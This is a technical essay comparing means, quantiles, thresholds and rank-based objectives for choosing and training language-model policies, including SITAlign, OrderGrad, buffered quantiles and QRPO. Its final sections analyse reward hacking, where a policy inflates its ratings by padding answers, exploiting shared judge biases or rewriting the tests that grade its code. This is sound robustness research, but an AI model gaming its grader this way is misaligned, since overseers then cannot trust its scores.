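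Paul Samuelson gave a related warning in *Risk and Uncertainty*. Some people accept a long series of favourable bets because they are virtually certain to come out ahead, but the improbable loss will be very large if it occurs. Suppose each bet is a coin toss that wins 2 or loses 1. The chance of a profit is 50% for one toss and above 99.9% for a hundred, but the largest possible loss grows from 1 to 100. The threshold rule takes into account only the change in the chance of a profit.

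As with quantiles, Manski proposes breaking ties by applying further thresholds in sequence. But exact ties between probabilities are rare except at 0 and 1, so the later thresholds seldom matter. If the sequence starts with "at least 2", A and C both have probability 1, and "at least 3" then selects C. If it starts with "at least 4", B wins immediately, and its many ratings of 1 have no effect.

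Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, recommends a related rule, "lexicographic safety first", for describing how poor farmers decide whether to invest in modern techniques. Roumasset thinks expected utility theory can describe these decisions only under highly restrictive assumptions.

Later thresholds have more influence if the earlier ones become minimum requirements. A developer might require a probability of at least .95 of avoiding a 1 and at least .85 of reaching a 3, and then maximize the probability of a 4 or higher. B fails the first requirement. A and C meet both, and the developer would choose A because its probability of a 4 or higher is .60, compared with .45 for C. This rule depends only on the order of the categories, but the developer has to justify two required probabilities as well as three thresholds.

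Insurers have long faced this problem. Their classical approach, described in Borch's *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, is to maximize expected profit subject to a limit on the probability of ruin. In Borch's example, a company that passes none of its risk to other insurers has an expected profit of 0.20 and a 30% chance of ruin. Passing on 80% of the portfolio reduces these to 0.12 and 20%, and passing on 90% reduces them to 0.11 and 12%. The theory does not determine which chance of ruin to accept. More than fifty years before Borch, the actuary Guldberg wrote that this must come from subjective judgment or outside conditions. Borch also objected that the rule ignores every property of the distribution except the mean and the probability of ruin. He preferred to maximize a utility function, which takes the whole distribution into account but requires the company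 to specify distances between outcomes.

### Satisficing in language models

Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for decisions that aim for a good enough option instead of the best one. In the simplest form of satisficing, a person sets a target and takes the first option that meets it. The threshold rule is more demanding because it requires choosing the option most likely to meet the target.

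*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. It does this while the model generates text, without retraining it.

To set a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 responses to each test prompt and scored them with a reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers used −12 as the threshold.

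SITAlign chooses each token, a word or part of a word, in turn. Let Q₁(z) be the expected helpfulness score of the finished response if the next token is z, and let Q₂(z) be its expected harmlessness score. The method maximizes the average of Q₁, minus a KL penalty with weight β, subject to the average of Q₂ being at least −12. The solution multiplies the original model's probability for each token by a factor proportional to

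exp((Q₁(z) + λ · Q₂(z)) / β)

The multiplier λ is zero if the model would exceed the threshold anyway, and positive if the threshold constrains the choice. Calculating λ exactly would take too long, so SITAlign approximates it. It also estimates the expected scores by completing the response with an existing model and scoring the result.

The experiments covered three pairs of criteria: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of summaries with their faithfulness to the source. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model, and the researchers counted how often each method won or tied. They set the thresholds so that SITAlign won or tied half the time on the second criterion. With those thresholds, SITAlign beat MOD, a leading method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards, on the first criterion in all three experiments. The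 margin in helpfulness was 22.3% when the second criterion was harmlessness and about 10% when it was humour.

MOD did better on the second criterion, so neither method was better on every criterion. The formula above is also a weighted combination of rewards, with a weight that SITAlign recalculates at every token, and different fixed weights might have brought MOD closer to the same result. The clearest support for using a threshold comes from a further test that varied it. As the threshold rose, helpfulness declined while performance on the second criterion improved and then levelled off, so raising the threshold beyond a certain point reduced helpfulness for little gain.

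SITAlign requires the average score from a reward model to meet a threshold, which is different from maximizing the probability of an acceptable human rating. The evidence that a score of −12 is acceptable comes from GPT-4, not from people. If half the possible responses score −2 and half score −22, the average is −12 and the requirement is met, although half the responses fall far below the threshold. An insurer's limit on the probability of ruin would not allow this, because it restricts how often failure occurs. The average also depends on the spacing of the scores, so stretching the bottom of the reward scale could make a policy fail a requirement it had met, even if the threshold moved with the scale.

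## Training a policy on quantiles and thresholds

Choosing among A, B and C requires only a ranking. Training a policy also requires the sizes of the differences between responses, because the algorithm has to weigh a gain on one response against a loss on another, and a better rating against a larger KL penalty. Ordinal invariance applies only to the ranking, so training on quantiles, unlike training on threshold probabilities, can depend on the spacing of the categories.

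### Averaging quantiles over responses

A developer concerned that judges disagree might keep the standard expected-reward objective but set each response's reward to a lower quantile of its ratings. Training then maximizes an average of quantiles, and respacing the rating scale can reverse the ranking of two such averages, as it did with medians averaged over two prompts.

If every response from one policy has a lower quantile of 3, while half of a second policy's responses have a lower quantile of 1 and the other half 4, the first policy has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Renumbering category 4 as 6, and category 5 as any higher number, keeps the categories in order but raises the second policy's average to 3.5, above the first policy's 3.

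The quantile of the pooled ratings avoids this problem because it involves no averaging. So does a quantile of the responses' quantiles, which is de Castro and Galvao's remedy for inconsistent plans. But both are awkward to train on, because the value of one response depends on all the others. Changing a rating from 2 to 3 may raise one policy's pooled quantile but not another's. Threshold probabilities are easier to train on because their average over responses is the pooled probability.

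### How the KL penalty depends on spacing

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known formula, which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy π₀, and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, so the trained policy gives it 73% of the time. If their rewards differ by 3, the trained policy gives it 95% of the time. The policy therefore depends on the size of the difference in reward, even when the ranking stays the same.

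A uniform rescaling does no harm, because multiplying β by the same factor cancels it. Matrenok and colleagues also show that N rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's policy, have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by N. Three rounds with a gap of 1 therefore also give 95%.

No choice of β can cancel an uneven respacing. The table shows what happens to three responses that are equally likely at the start.

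| Rewards | β | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | .09 | .24 | .67 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 1 | .02 | .05 | .94 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 2 | .10 | .16 | .74 |

Doubling β restores the ratio between the best response and the worst, but the middle response then gets too little.

The penalty affects pooled quantiles too. Suppose B is the reference policy, each response always earns the same rating, and the developer maximizes the pooled 10% quantile minus the KL penalty with β = 10. To raise the quantile to some category, the policy must bring the probability of lower ratings just under .10. It incurs the smallest KL penalty by scaling down the probabilities of all responses below that category by one common factor and scaling up the rest by another. The last two columns give the quantile minus the penalty under two spacings.

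| 10% quantile after training | KL needed | Values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Values 1, 4, 4.1, 4.2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (no change) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poor | .037 | 1.63 | 3.63 |
| Fair | .072 | 2.28 | 3.38 |
| Good | .116 | 2.84 | 3.04 |
| Excellent | .293 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

With equal steps between ratings, raising the 10% quantile all the way to "good" is worthwhile. With the other spacing, most of the gain comes from moving the quantile out of "bad", and training raises it only to "poor".

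Threshold probabilities and win rates keep the same numerical values under every respacing, so the same β always leads to the same trained policy.

### The gradient of each objective

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the mean, Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the usual likelihood-ratio form. For a single response y with reward R, it is

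∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(y)]

The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes y more probable. The algorithm samples responses and pushes each one's probability up in proportion to its reward. Usually it first subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples, from each reward, so that below-average responses become less probable. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

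To train on a threshold probability, the developer replaces R with a binary reward that is 1 if the rating is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Nothing else changes, so any algorithm that maximizes a mean will work.

Quantiles need a different formula. Let q be the τ-quantile of a reward that varies continuously, with cumulative distribution F and density f. By definition F(q) always equals τ. When a change in the parameters alters F, q has to move by just enough to keep this true, which gives

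∇q = −∇F(r) / f(r), evaluated at r = q

The numerator measures how fast the probability of a reward at or below the current quantile is falling. Dividing by the density turns this change in probability into a distance along the reward scale.

The quantile q and the density f are both unknown during training. Jiang and colleagues leave out f, which is positive and therefore affects only the length of the step, not its direction. They keep a running estimate of q, which rises by an amount proportional to τ whenever a reward exceeds it and otherwise falls by an amount proportional to 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the frequent small rises and rare large falls balance when a tenth of the rewards lie at or below the estimate.

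The remaining factor, −∇F(q), is the gradient of the probability that the reward exceeds q. Training on a quantile is therefore training on a threshold that moves as the policy improves. The direction of the step depends only on the order of the rewards. Smoothly changing the spacing between rewards without reordering them stretches or shrinks the scale around q. This changes the length of ∇q, which matters once the developer subtracts a KL penalty or averages over prompts.

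All this assumes a continuous reward. On a five-category scale, the cumulative distribution is a step function and has no density. A's 10% quantile is 2, because 12% of its ratings are 2s. If training reduces that share to 11%, the quantile is still 2, but once the share drops below 10%, the quantile jumps to 3. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent has no signal for moving the policy toward the next jump.

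A developer could still use the moving threshold, rewarding A for ratings of at least 3 until its 10% quantile reaches 3, and then for ratings of at least 4. This method uses only the order of the categories. But Jiang and colleagues prove convergence only for continuous distributions, so their guarantee does not cover categorical ratings.

Subtracting a quantile from the rewards as a baseline still leaves the mean as the objective. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses this for answers that are either right or wrong. The median reward in a batch is 0 if at most half the answers are right and 1 otherwise. With the median as the baseline, the algorithm therefore learns only from successes on hard problems and only from failures on easy ones, and it switches abruptly at a success rate of one half.

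### OrderGrad

Another way to obtain a usable gradient is to smooth the quantile. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, do this with sorted samples. Their method, OrderGrad, imagines drawing k responses and sorting their rewards from R(1), the lowest, to R(k), the highest. It maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum:

J = E[α₁ · R(1) + α₂ · R(2) + … + α_k · R(k)]

The developer chooses k and the weights. Putting all the weight on the middle of three rewards gives the expected median of three draws. Putting equal weights on the lowest few rewards approximates CVaR, and putting all the weight on the highest gives the best of k. The jth lowest reward lies near the j/(k + 1) quantile, so the lowest of nine draws can approximate the 10% quantile.

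OrderGrad estimates the gradient of J from a batch of N responses, where N is larger than k:

1. Score every response in the batch.
2. For each response, form all the groups of k that include it, and average the weighted sum over these groups.
3. Do the same for all the groups of k that leave it out.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the response's advantage.
5. Multiply each response's ∇log π(y) by its advantage, average over the batch and multiply by k.

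Suppose a batch of four responses has the ratings 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the objective is the median of three.

| Rating | Average median with it | Median without it | Advantage for the median | Advantage for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 4 | −0.67 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 3 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 3 | +0.67 | +2.33 |

The 1 and the 5 dominate the update under the mean, but under the median the 5 gets no more credit than the 4, and the 1 is penalized no more than the 3.

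Parmas and colleagues prove that these estimates are correct on average for any fixed k and weights. An algorithm can compute them without listing the groups, by sorting the batch once and applying weights computed in advance. This takes roughly a millisecond for a batch of about 10,000.

### Why smoothing brings spacing back

OrderGrad's estimate is unbiased for J, but J is not a quantile. Parmas and colleagues show that the expected reward at any given rank among the draws is a weighted average of all the quantiles. For the median of three draws, the weight at level u is 6u(1 − u), which peaks at the median and is zero only at u = 0 and u = 1. A weighted average of quantiles depends on the spacing of the categories, as in Nguyen's rules for committees.

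In the batch above, changing the value of category 1 to −5 has no effect, because no group of three has a median of 1. In a batch with ratings 1, 1, 4 and 5, two of the four groups of three have a median of 1, so the same change lowers the advantage of each rating of 1 from −2 to −6.

The effect is large enough to reverse the order of A and B. The following example does not come from *Order-Grad*. The median of three draws is at or below a category when at least two of the draws are. If each draw is at or below the category with probability F, the median is at or below it with probability 3F² − 2F³.

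| Probability that the median of three is at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | .040 | .352 | .972 | 1 |
| B | .104 | .156 | .216 | .425 | 1 |

With the values 1 to 5, the expected median is 5 minus the sum of the first four entries in the row, which is 4.10 for B and 3.64 for A. If category 1 is changed to −5, B's score falls by 6 × .104, to 3.47, because its median of three is a 1 with probability .104. A never receives a 1, so it stays at 3.64 and moves ahead of B. B's exact median is "excellent" and A's is "good" under both spacings.

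The smoothed median is less sensitive than the mean to the value assigned to category 1. A overtakes B on the mean once that value drops below −0.1, but A overtakes B on the expected median of three draws only once it drops below about −3.4. More draws reduce the sensitivity further, because the chance that B's median is a 1 falls from 20% with one draw to 10.4% with three and 1.2% with eleven. However, more draws also add noise. In a test with CVaR, Parmas and colleagues found that a larger k brought the average gradient estimate closer to the exact gradient but made individual estimates more variable.

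### What Parmas and colleagues tested

The language-model experiments optimized for the top of the reward distribution. Parmas and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main objective was the average of the two best rewards out of four. They used five mathematics benchmarks to compare it with GRPO, a standard method that optimizes the mean reward.

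| | 4B model, GRPO | 4B model, OrderGrad | 7B model, GRPO | 7B model, OrderGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt | 41.1% | 41.5% | 42.3% | 40.6% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 71.9% | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.8% |

So OrderGrad mainly helped the models find a solution eventually. This fits the objective, which gives a small rise in success rate twice as much weight as the mean does on problems the model almost never solves, and almost no weight on problems it almost always solves.

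In a further experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for correctness on its two best answers and penalized for length on its two longest. It solved 40.3% of problems in one attempt, almost as many as without the penalty, and its answers were much shorter. GRPO with a length penalty on every answer reached only 15.7%.

These results provide little evidence about medians or lower quantiles of ratings. With only two possible rewards, the spacing between them cannot matter, and an objective built from the best answers is the opposite of a cautious one. Parmas and colleagues tried cautious objectives only on small artificial problems. In a simulated market with occasional crashes, a policy trained on the worst 20% of outcomes lost money in 0.5% of runs, compared with 35% for one trained on the mean, but its average return was lower, at 10.7% instead of 14.6%. In fitting a line to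 data with 12% false labels, the median objective had an error of 0.064 on clean data, compared with 1.1 for the mean. One could reasonably expect similar results from a language model with noisy ratings, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Buffered quantiles

A simpler kind of smoothing averages the quantiles just below the target. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, call this a lower-buffered quantile. With a buffer of width w, it is

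(1/w) · ∫ Q(u) du, for u from τ − w to τ

As w shrinks, the buffered quantile approaches the ordinary τ-quantile. When w equals τ, the buffer covers the whole lower tail and the buffered quantile is CVaR. With τ = 0.3 and w = 0.2, it is 2.90 for A, 1.75 for B and 3 for C. The values for A and B lie between their CVaRs and their ordinary 30% quantiles.

The buffer helps with training only when it contains a jump from one category to the next. B receives a 4 or lower with probability .45, so its quantile jumps from 4 to 5 at the .45 level. The table shows B's buffered median for three widths.

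| Width | Levels covered | B's ratings there | Buffered median |
|---|---|---|---|
| .04 | .46 to .50 | 5 only | 5 |
| .10 | .40 to .50 | 4 and 5 | 4.50 |
| .30 | .20 to .50 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3.67 |

The narrowest buffer gives the exact median, but its gradient is still zero. The middle buffer has a gradient. It contains only one jump, from 4 to 5, so the size of that gap affects the gradient's size but not its direction. The widest buffer mixes several gaps, so the spacing can reverse a ranking. At this width, B has a buffered median of 3.67 and C has 3. Setting category 2 to −5, and category 1 lower still, reduces B's figure to 2.50 and puts C ahead. On a short scale, then, a buffered quantile has a gradient only when the spacing affects it.

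### Rewards that accumulate over many steps

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues designed the buffer for sequential problems, in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects a reward after each, and the goal is a high τ-quantile of the total reward. The agent has to estimate from experience how its actions affect what happens next, and small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the quantile. This also happens with ordinary ratings. More than a fifth of the time, a sample of 100 ratings of A will contain fewer than ten 2s, and the estimated 10% quantile will then be 3 instead of 2.

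Theorists measure such learning by regret, which here is the total shortfall in the τ-quantile, relative to the best policy, over all episodes so far. An earlier paper, *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), proved an upper bound on regret for an algorithm that uses exact quantiles. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. But it contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), where H is the number of steps per episode and κ is a lower limit on the size of the probability jumps. With κ = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁴.

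The buffered algorithm removes the exponential dependence on H. Its buffer narrows slowly over the episodes, and apart from logarithmic factors the bound on regret has the order

e^(τ/ρ) + H² · √(states × actions × episodes)

The constant ρ measures how close the quantile is to jumping. For one policy, it is the distance between τ and the cumulative probability just below the quantile, which for B's median is .50 − .45 = .05. The bound uses the smallest such distance over all policies. The bound's first term does not grow with the number of episodes, but for the median it is about 22,000 if ρ is .05 and about 5 × 10²¹ if ρ is .01.

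Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. The same paper proves that for every learning algorithm there are two-state environments where expected regret is at least a constant times (H/ρ) · √(actions × episodes). When ρ is small, a tiny change in probabilities can move the quantile from the bottom of the scale to the top, and any algorithm needs a lot of data to detect so small a change.

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities may be unable to compute the exact quantile of a fixed policy's total reward. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that deciding whether this quantile is at most a given value is PP-hard, even with two states and one action. PP is a class of problems that includes all of NP, so researchers don't expect to find a fast general method. The mean of the total is the sum of the means at each step, but a quantile depends on the total's whole distribution, which can have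 2⁵⁰ different values when there are two possible rewards at each of 50 steps.

Buffered quantiles are just as hard to compute exactly, so smoothing does not help. Threshold probabilities are also hard to compute exactly, because if we could quickly compute the probability of a total of c or less, we could compare it with τ to answer the question about the quantile. In practice, sampling gives approximate answers to both. The hardness result does not apply to a response that receives a single rating at the end, because its distribution consists of only five probabilities.

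In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian (2026) gave up exactness to make the method practical for larger problems. Neural networks predict a fixed set of quantiles of the future reward, and the agent picks the action with the best buffered quantile. The networks take as input only the current step, the current state and the reward collected so far, rather than the full history.

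One test was a game in which a seller has ten chances to accept a random offer between 0 and 24. The method came closer to the best attainable quantile than two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, but the version that models the environment explicitly came closer still. The problem is small and each method was run only three times, so the result shows little more than that the approach can work.

### Training on ranks

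Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, has a name that suggests quantile maximization. In fact it replaces each reward by its rank. The rank of a response y is the probability that a response y′ from the reference policy scores no higher on the same prompt:

rank(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y))

The reason for doing this is computational. In principle, one could train a model directly on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, using a fixed set of responses. But the formula contains Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and a few very high rewards dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards are normally distributed and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks remove the problem. When the rewards are continuous, the ranks of the reference policy's own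 responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

Training is then an ordinary regression that moves β · log(π/π₀) for each response towards the response's rank minus β · log Z. With β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.77, so the target is positive only for responses that rank in the top 23% under the reference policy. The resulting policy resembles one that draws 11 responses from the reference policy and keeps the best.

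QRPO maximizes the mean rank, which is the win rate against the reference policy with ties counted as full wins. Maximizing the mean rank differs from maximizing a quantile, as policies A, B and C show. If all three answer a single prompt and C is the reference, the five categories have ranks 0, 0, .55, 1 and 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | .754 | .728 | .753 |
| Win rate with half-ties | .56 | .68 | .50 |
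| Median | 4 | 5 | 3 |

B has the highest median and the lowest mean rank. The treatment of ties alone moves B from first place to last, although it would matter much less with finely graded scores.

Changing the gaps between scores without changing their order doesn't affect the ranks, so the trained policy stays the same, even with a KL penalty. But if each response's score is the mean of several judges' ratings, changing the gaps between ratings before they are averaged can change the order of the responses that QRPO ranks.

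Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other methods that train on fixed data: DPO, SimPO and REBEL. DPO and SimPO learn from which of two responses is better, and REBEL learns from the difference between their rewards. Each method got a budget of 225 trained models. The chat results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions. The last row shows the share of tests that the models' programs passed on LeetCode programming problems.

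| Starting model and training data | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 26.1% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, usually by a small margin. It needed surprisingly little information about ranks. The best models on Magpie-Air used a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated rank was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise.

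QRPO's policies were also less biased towards long answers than those of DPO and SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which its developers had trained to resist length bias. REBEL, which uses the same rewards without ranking them, also showed little length bias, so ranks are probably not the cause. None of the experiments isolates the effect of replacing rewards with ranks, or tests whether QRPO improves the worst responses. Improving those is the aim of quantile-guided alignment, which sets targets for chosen quantiles of the reward.

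Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ranks become less informative when the policy becomes much better than its reference. In the example with C as the reference, a 4 and a 5 both have rank 1 because C never does better than a 4, so a policy that always earns 4s gains nothing by earning 5s. They suggest training in rounds and using each round's result as the reference for the next. But a new reference can reverse the order of two policies, as it can with win rates.

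## How each objective responds to inflated or corrupted ratings

Training moves a policy towards whatever raises its score, including outputs that are mistakenly rated too highly. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues group exploits by target. A model can exploit surface features such as length, fake its reasoning, exploit the judge, or tamper with the surrounding software, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its code. The choice between means, quantiles and thresholds depends less on the target than on how many ratings are wrong, how far off they are and whether the judges make the same mistakes.

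A few judges may be wrong about a response that the others rate correctly. All the judges may share a bias, for example towards long answers. A reward model whose scores have no upper limit may occasionally give an enormous score to a worthless response. Even when the errors are purely random, the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

### When some of the ratings are false

Suppose someone can replace a fraction ε of a policy's ratings with any other ratings on the scale. Each replacement raises a rating by at most the range of the scale, so the mean rises by at most ε times the range. With values 1 to 5 and ε = .05, that is .20. This bound depends on the values assigned to the categories, and it rises to .50 if category 1 has the value −5 instead of 1. A threshold probability changes by at most ε, however the categories are spaced.

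For a quantile, let F be the cumulative distribution before the replacement and G the one afterwards. The replacement lowers the cumulative probability at any category by at most ε:

G(r) ≥ F(r) − ε

At the original (τ + ε)-quantile, F is at least τ + ε, so G is at least τ. The new τ-quantile is therefore at most the original (τ + ε)-quantile. By the same reasoning, it is at least the original (τ − ε)-quantile.

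Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, use these bounds in the other direction, starting from the observed data and asking what the true values could be. They quote an estimate by other statisticians that 1% to 10% of routine data are gross errors. If up to 5% of the ratings of A, B and C are false, the true values lie in these ranges:

| | A | B | C |
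|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.38 to 3.73 | 3.60 to 4.00 | 3.30 to 3.55 |
| Median | 4 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 10% quantile | 2 or 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of at least 4 | .55 to .65 | .65 to .75 | .40 to .50 |

If rating errors were random, the ranges would be narrower, and A's true probability of at least 4 would lie between .58 and .63. But a policy that learns to inflate its ratings produces errors that aren't random, so the wider ranges are the relevant ones.

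The objectives also differ in how much inflation it takes to change a ranking. A has to turn a little over 7% of its ratings from 2s into 5s to overtake B on the mean. It has to falsify more than 10% to overtake B on the probability of a rating of at least 4, and more than 40% to draw level on the median.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it to the edge of its range. For unbounded scores, it is zero for the mean, which a single extreme value can move any distance, and one half for the median. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies breakdown points to panels of AI judges and notes that earlier work on these panels averaged the scores without justifying the choice. For judges who score several qualities at once, it recommends the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. The geometric median also has a breakdown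 point of one half, but because it depends on distances, changing the spacing between score levels can change which response it favours.

Some recent evaluations already use medians, including *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which takes the median of five AI jurors' scores for medical answers. If one juror gives 0.6 and four give 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0.1. The paper's conclusion that two unreliable jurors cannot affect the verdict is too strong. If three honest jurors give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their median is 0.3, but two further scores of 1 raise the panel's median to 0.6. Two bad jurors out of five can push the median to either end of the range of honest scores, but not beyond it.

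### Why a low quantile is hard to raise and easy to lower

Raising the 10% quantile can take far more false ratings than lowering it. If everyone rates a response 1, raising its 10% quantile to 5 requires falsifying more than 90% of the ratings. If everyone rates it 5, falsifying 10% of the ratings is enough to lower the 10% quantile to 1. In general, raising a τ-quantile from the bottom of the scale to the top requires falsifying more than a fraction 1 − τ of the ratings, and lowering it from the top to the bottom requires falsifying a fraction τ. For the median, both fractions are about half.

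A policy that games its ratings tries to raise them, and a low quantile is hard to raise this way. As long as a tenth of the judges see through a trick and give the response a 1, its 10% quantile stays at 1. But a tenth of the judges can also keep a good response's score low. If that many dislike any mention of a certain subject, training will steer the policy away from it, however useful the answers are.

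The median and the probability of at least 4 have the opposite weakness, because neither would change if the 1s that make up a fifth of B's ratings were 3s. This insensitivity helps if the judges who gave the 1s were careless. But if they were the only ones who checked the facts, the median discounts the correct ratings as outliers. Robust statistical methods rely on most ratings being accurate, and that assumption becomes less reliable when a policy learns to sound convincing.

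With ten or fewer judges, the 10% quantile of the ratings is their minimum, because the lowest rating alone makes up at least 10% of them. The minimum is a poor estimate of the true quantile and can be too high or too low. If a response has A's rating distribution, its true 10% quantile is 2, but five judges will all give it a 3 or higher 53% of the time. If a response deserves a 5 from everyone and each judge mistakenly gives a 1 with probability .05, its true 10% quantile is 5, but the minimum of five ratings is 1 in 23% of cases.

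### Inflating ratings near the pivotal category

The quantile bound is a worst case. How much a policy can gain depends on how close the cumulative probability is to τ.

Moving 6% of C's ratings from 3 to 4 leaves 49% at 3 and raises its median from 3 to 4, while its mean rises by only .06. Moving 5% of A's ratings from 2 to 5 leaves 7% at 2, which also raises its 10% quantile by a whole category, from 2 to 3. Moving any share above 2% from 2 to 3 would have had the same effect. B's 10% quantile doesn't move until more than 10% of its ratings have left category 1.

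A policy trained on a quantile therefore gains most by inflating the ratings just below the next jump, and it can let other ratings fall to do so. If C moves 6% of its ratings from 3 to 4 and lets the remaining 3s fall to 1s, its median rises to 4 even though its mean drops from 3.45 to 2.53.

A threshold objective has a similar weak point, but at a fixed rating. If the threshold is "good" (4), raising a 3 to a 4 counts as much as raising a 1 to a 4, and is probably easier. A policy trained on this objective will therefore probably improve borderline answers and neglect bad ones. If the rating steps are equal, the mean gives three times as much credit for the larger improvement.

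### Raters who exaggerate

Raters sometimes have a stake in the result and misreport on purpose. Rostek analyses a poll in which a planner asks N citizens how dense a road network they want, from 0 to 1. Each citizen's ideal density is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and citizens like the outcome less the further it is from their ideal. The planner announces in advance whether the mean or the median answer will set the density.

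If the mean decides, a citizen with ideal density θ expects the others to average one half and picks the answer that brings the overall mean to θ:

answer = 1/2 + N · (θ − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1

With five citizens, someone who wants a density of .55 answers .75, and everyone who wants more than .6 answers 1. With a thousand citizens, almost everyone answers 0 or 1, so the mean is roughly the share who want a density above one half. If all five citizens in the smaller group want a density between .1 and .39, they all answer 0 and the planner builds nothing, which none of them wants.

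If the median answer decides the outcome, nobody gains by exaggerating. A citizen whose ideal is above the median doesn't change it by answering even higher, and answering below the median can only lower it. The same is true of any quantile. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the mean for every number of citizens, even though the planner wanted to maximize total welfare and the mean of the true ideals would have been best for that.

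The result carries over poorly to training a policy. In the poll, strategic voters can distort the ratings, but the roads have no way to influence the voters. In reward hacking, the policy being rated can distort the ratings by changing what the judges see, even if the judges are honest. It can also influence most of them at once, whereas Rostek's argument concerns one voter acting alone.

Even for strategic raters, the result applies only to setting a single quantity, not to choosing between responses. Suppose three judges rate response X 5, 3 and 3 and response Y 4, 5 and 2. Y wins with a median of 4 against 3. The first judge prefers X and can make it win by rating Y 1 instead of 4, which lowers Y's median to 2. The median limits how far one judge can move each response's score, but a judge can still gain by rating dishonestly.

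### Errors that all judges share

Suppose every judge rates long answers one category higher, unless they are already at the top, and A learns to write long answers without otherwise changing. A's ratings are now 12% 3s, 28% 4s and 60% 5s.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.58 | 4.48 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |
| 10% quantile | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of at least 4 | .60 | .88 |

Every objective rises when the policy can inflate every rating. The earlier bounds offer no protection because they depend on the fraction of ratings that the policy can falsify, which is now 1. A different summary of the ratings wouldn't help either, because if padding gives a mediocre answer the same rating distribution as a good one, any objective computed from that distribution must score the two answers equally.

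Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of inflating each of five judges' ratings. If the judges err independently, the trick inflates a majority of the ratings, and therefore the median, 5.8% of the time. It inflates all five, and therefore the minimum, 0.03% of the time. If the judges always err together, both figures are 20%. Training makes this worse because it steers the policy towards responses that all the judges overrate.

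Judges built from language models are especially likely to share mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on an AI judge's ratings inherits the judge's blind spots, and that training policies and judges alternately can entrench them. As a precaution, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal consultation, uses judges from three companies and does not let a judge score models from its own company. It combines three judges' scores by taking the median, which one bad judge cannot push outside the range of the other two. When only two judges remain, it uses the mean, so half of either judge's error enters the score.

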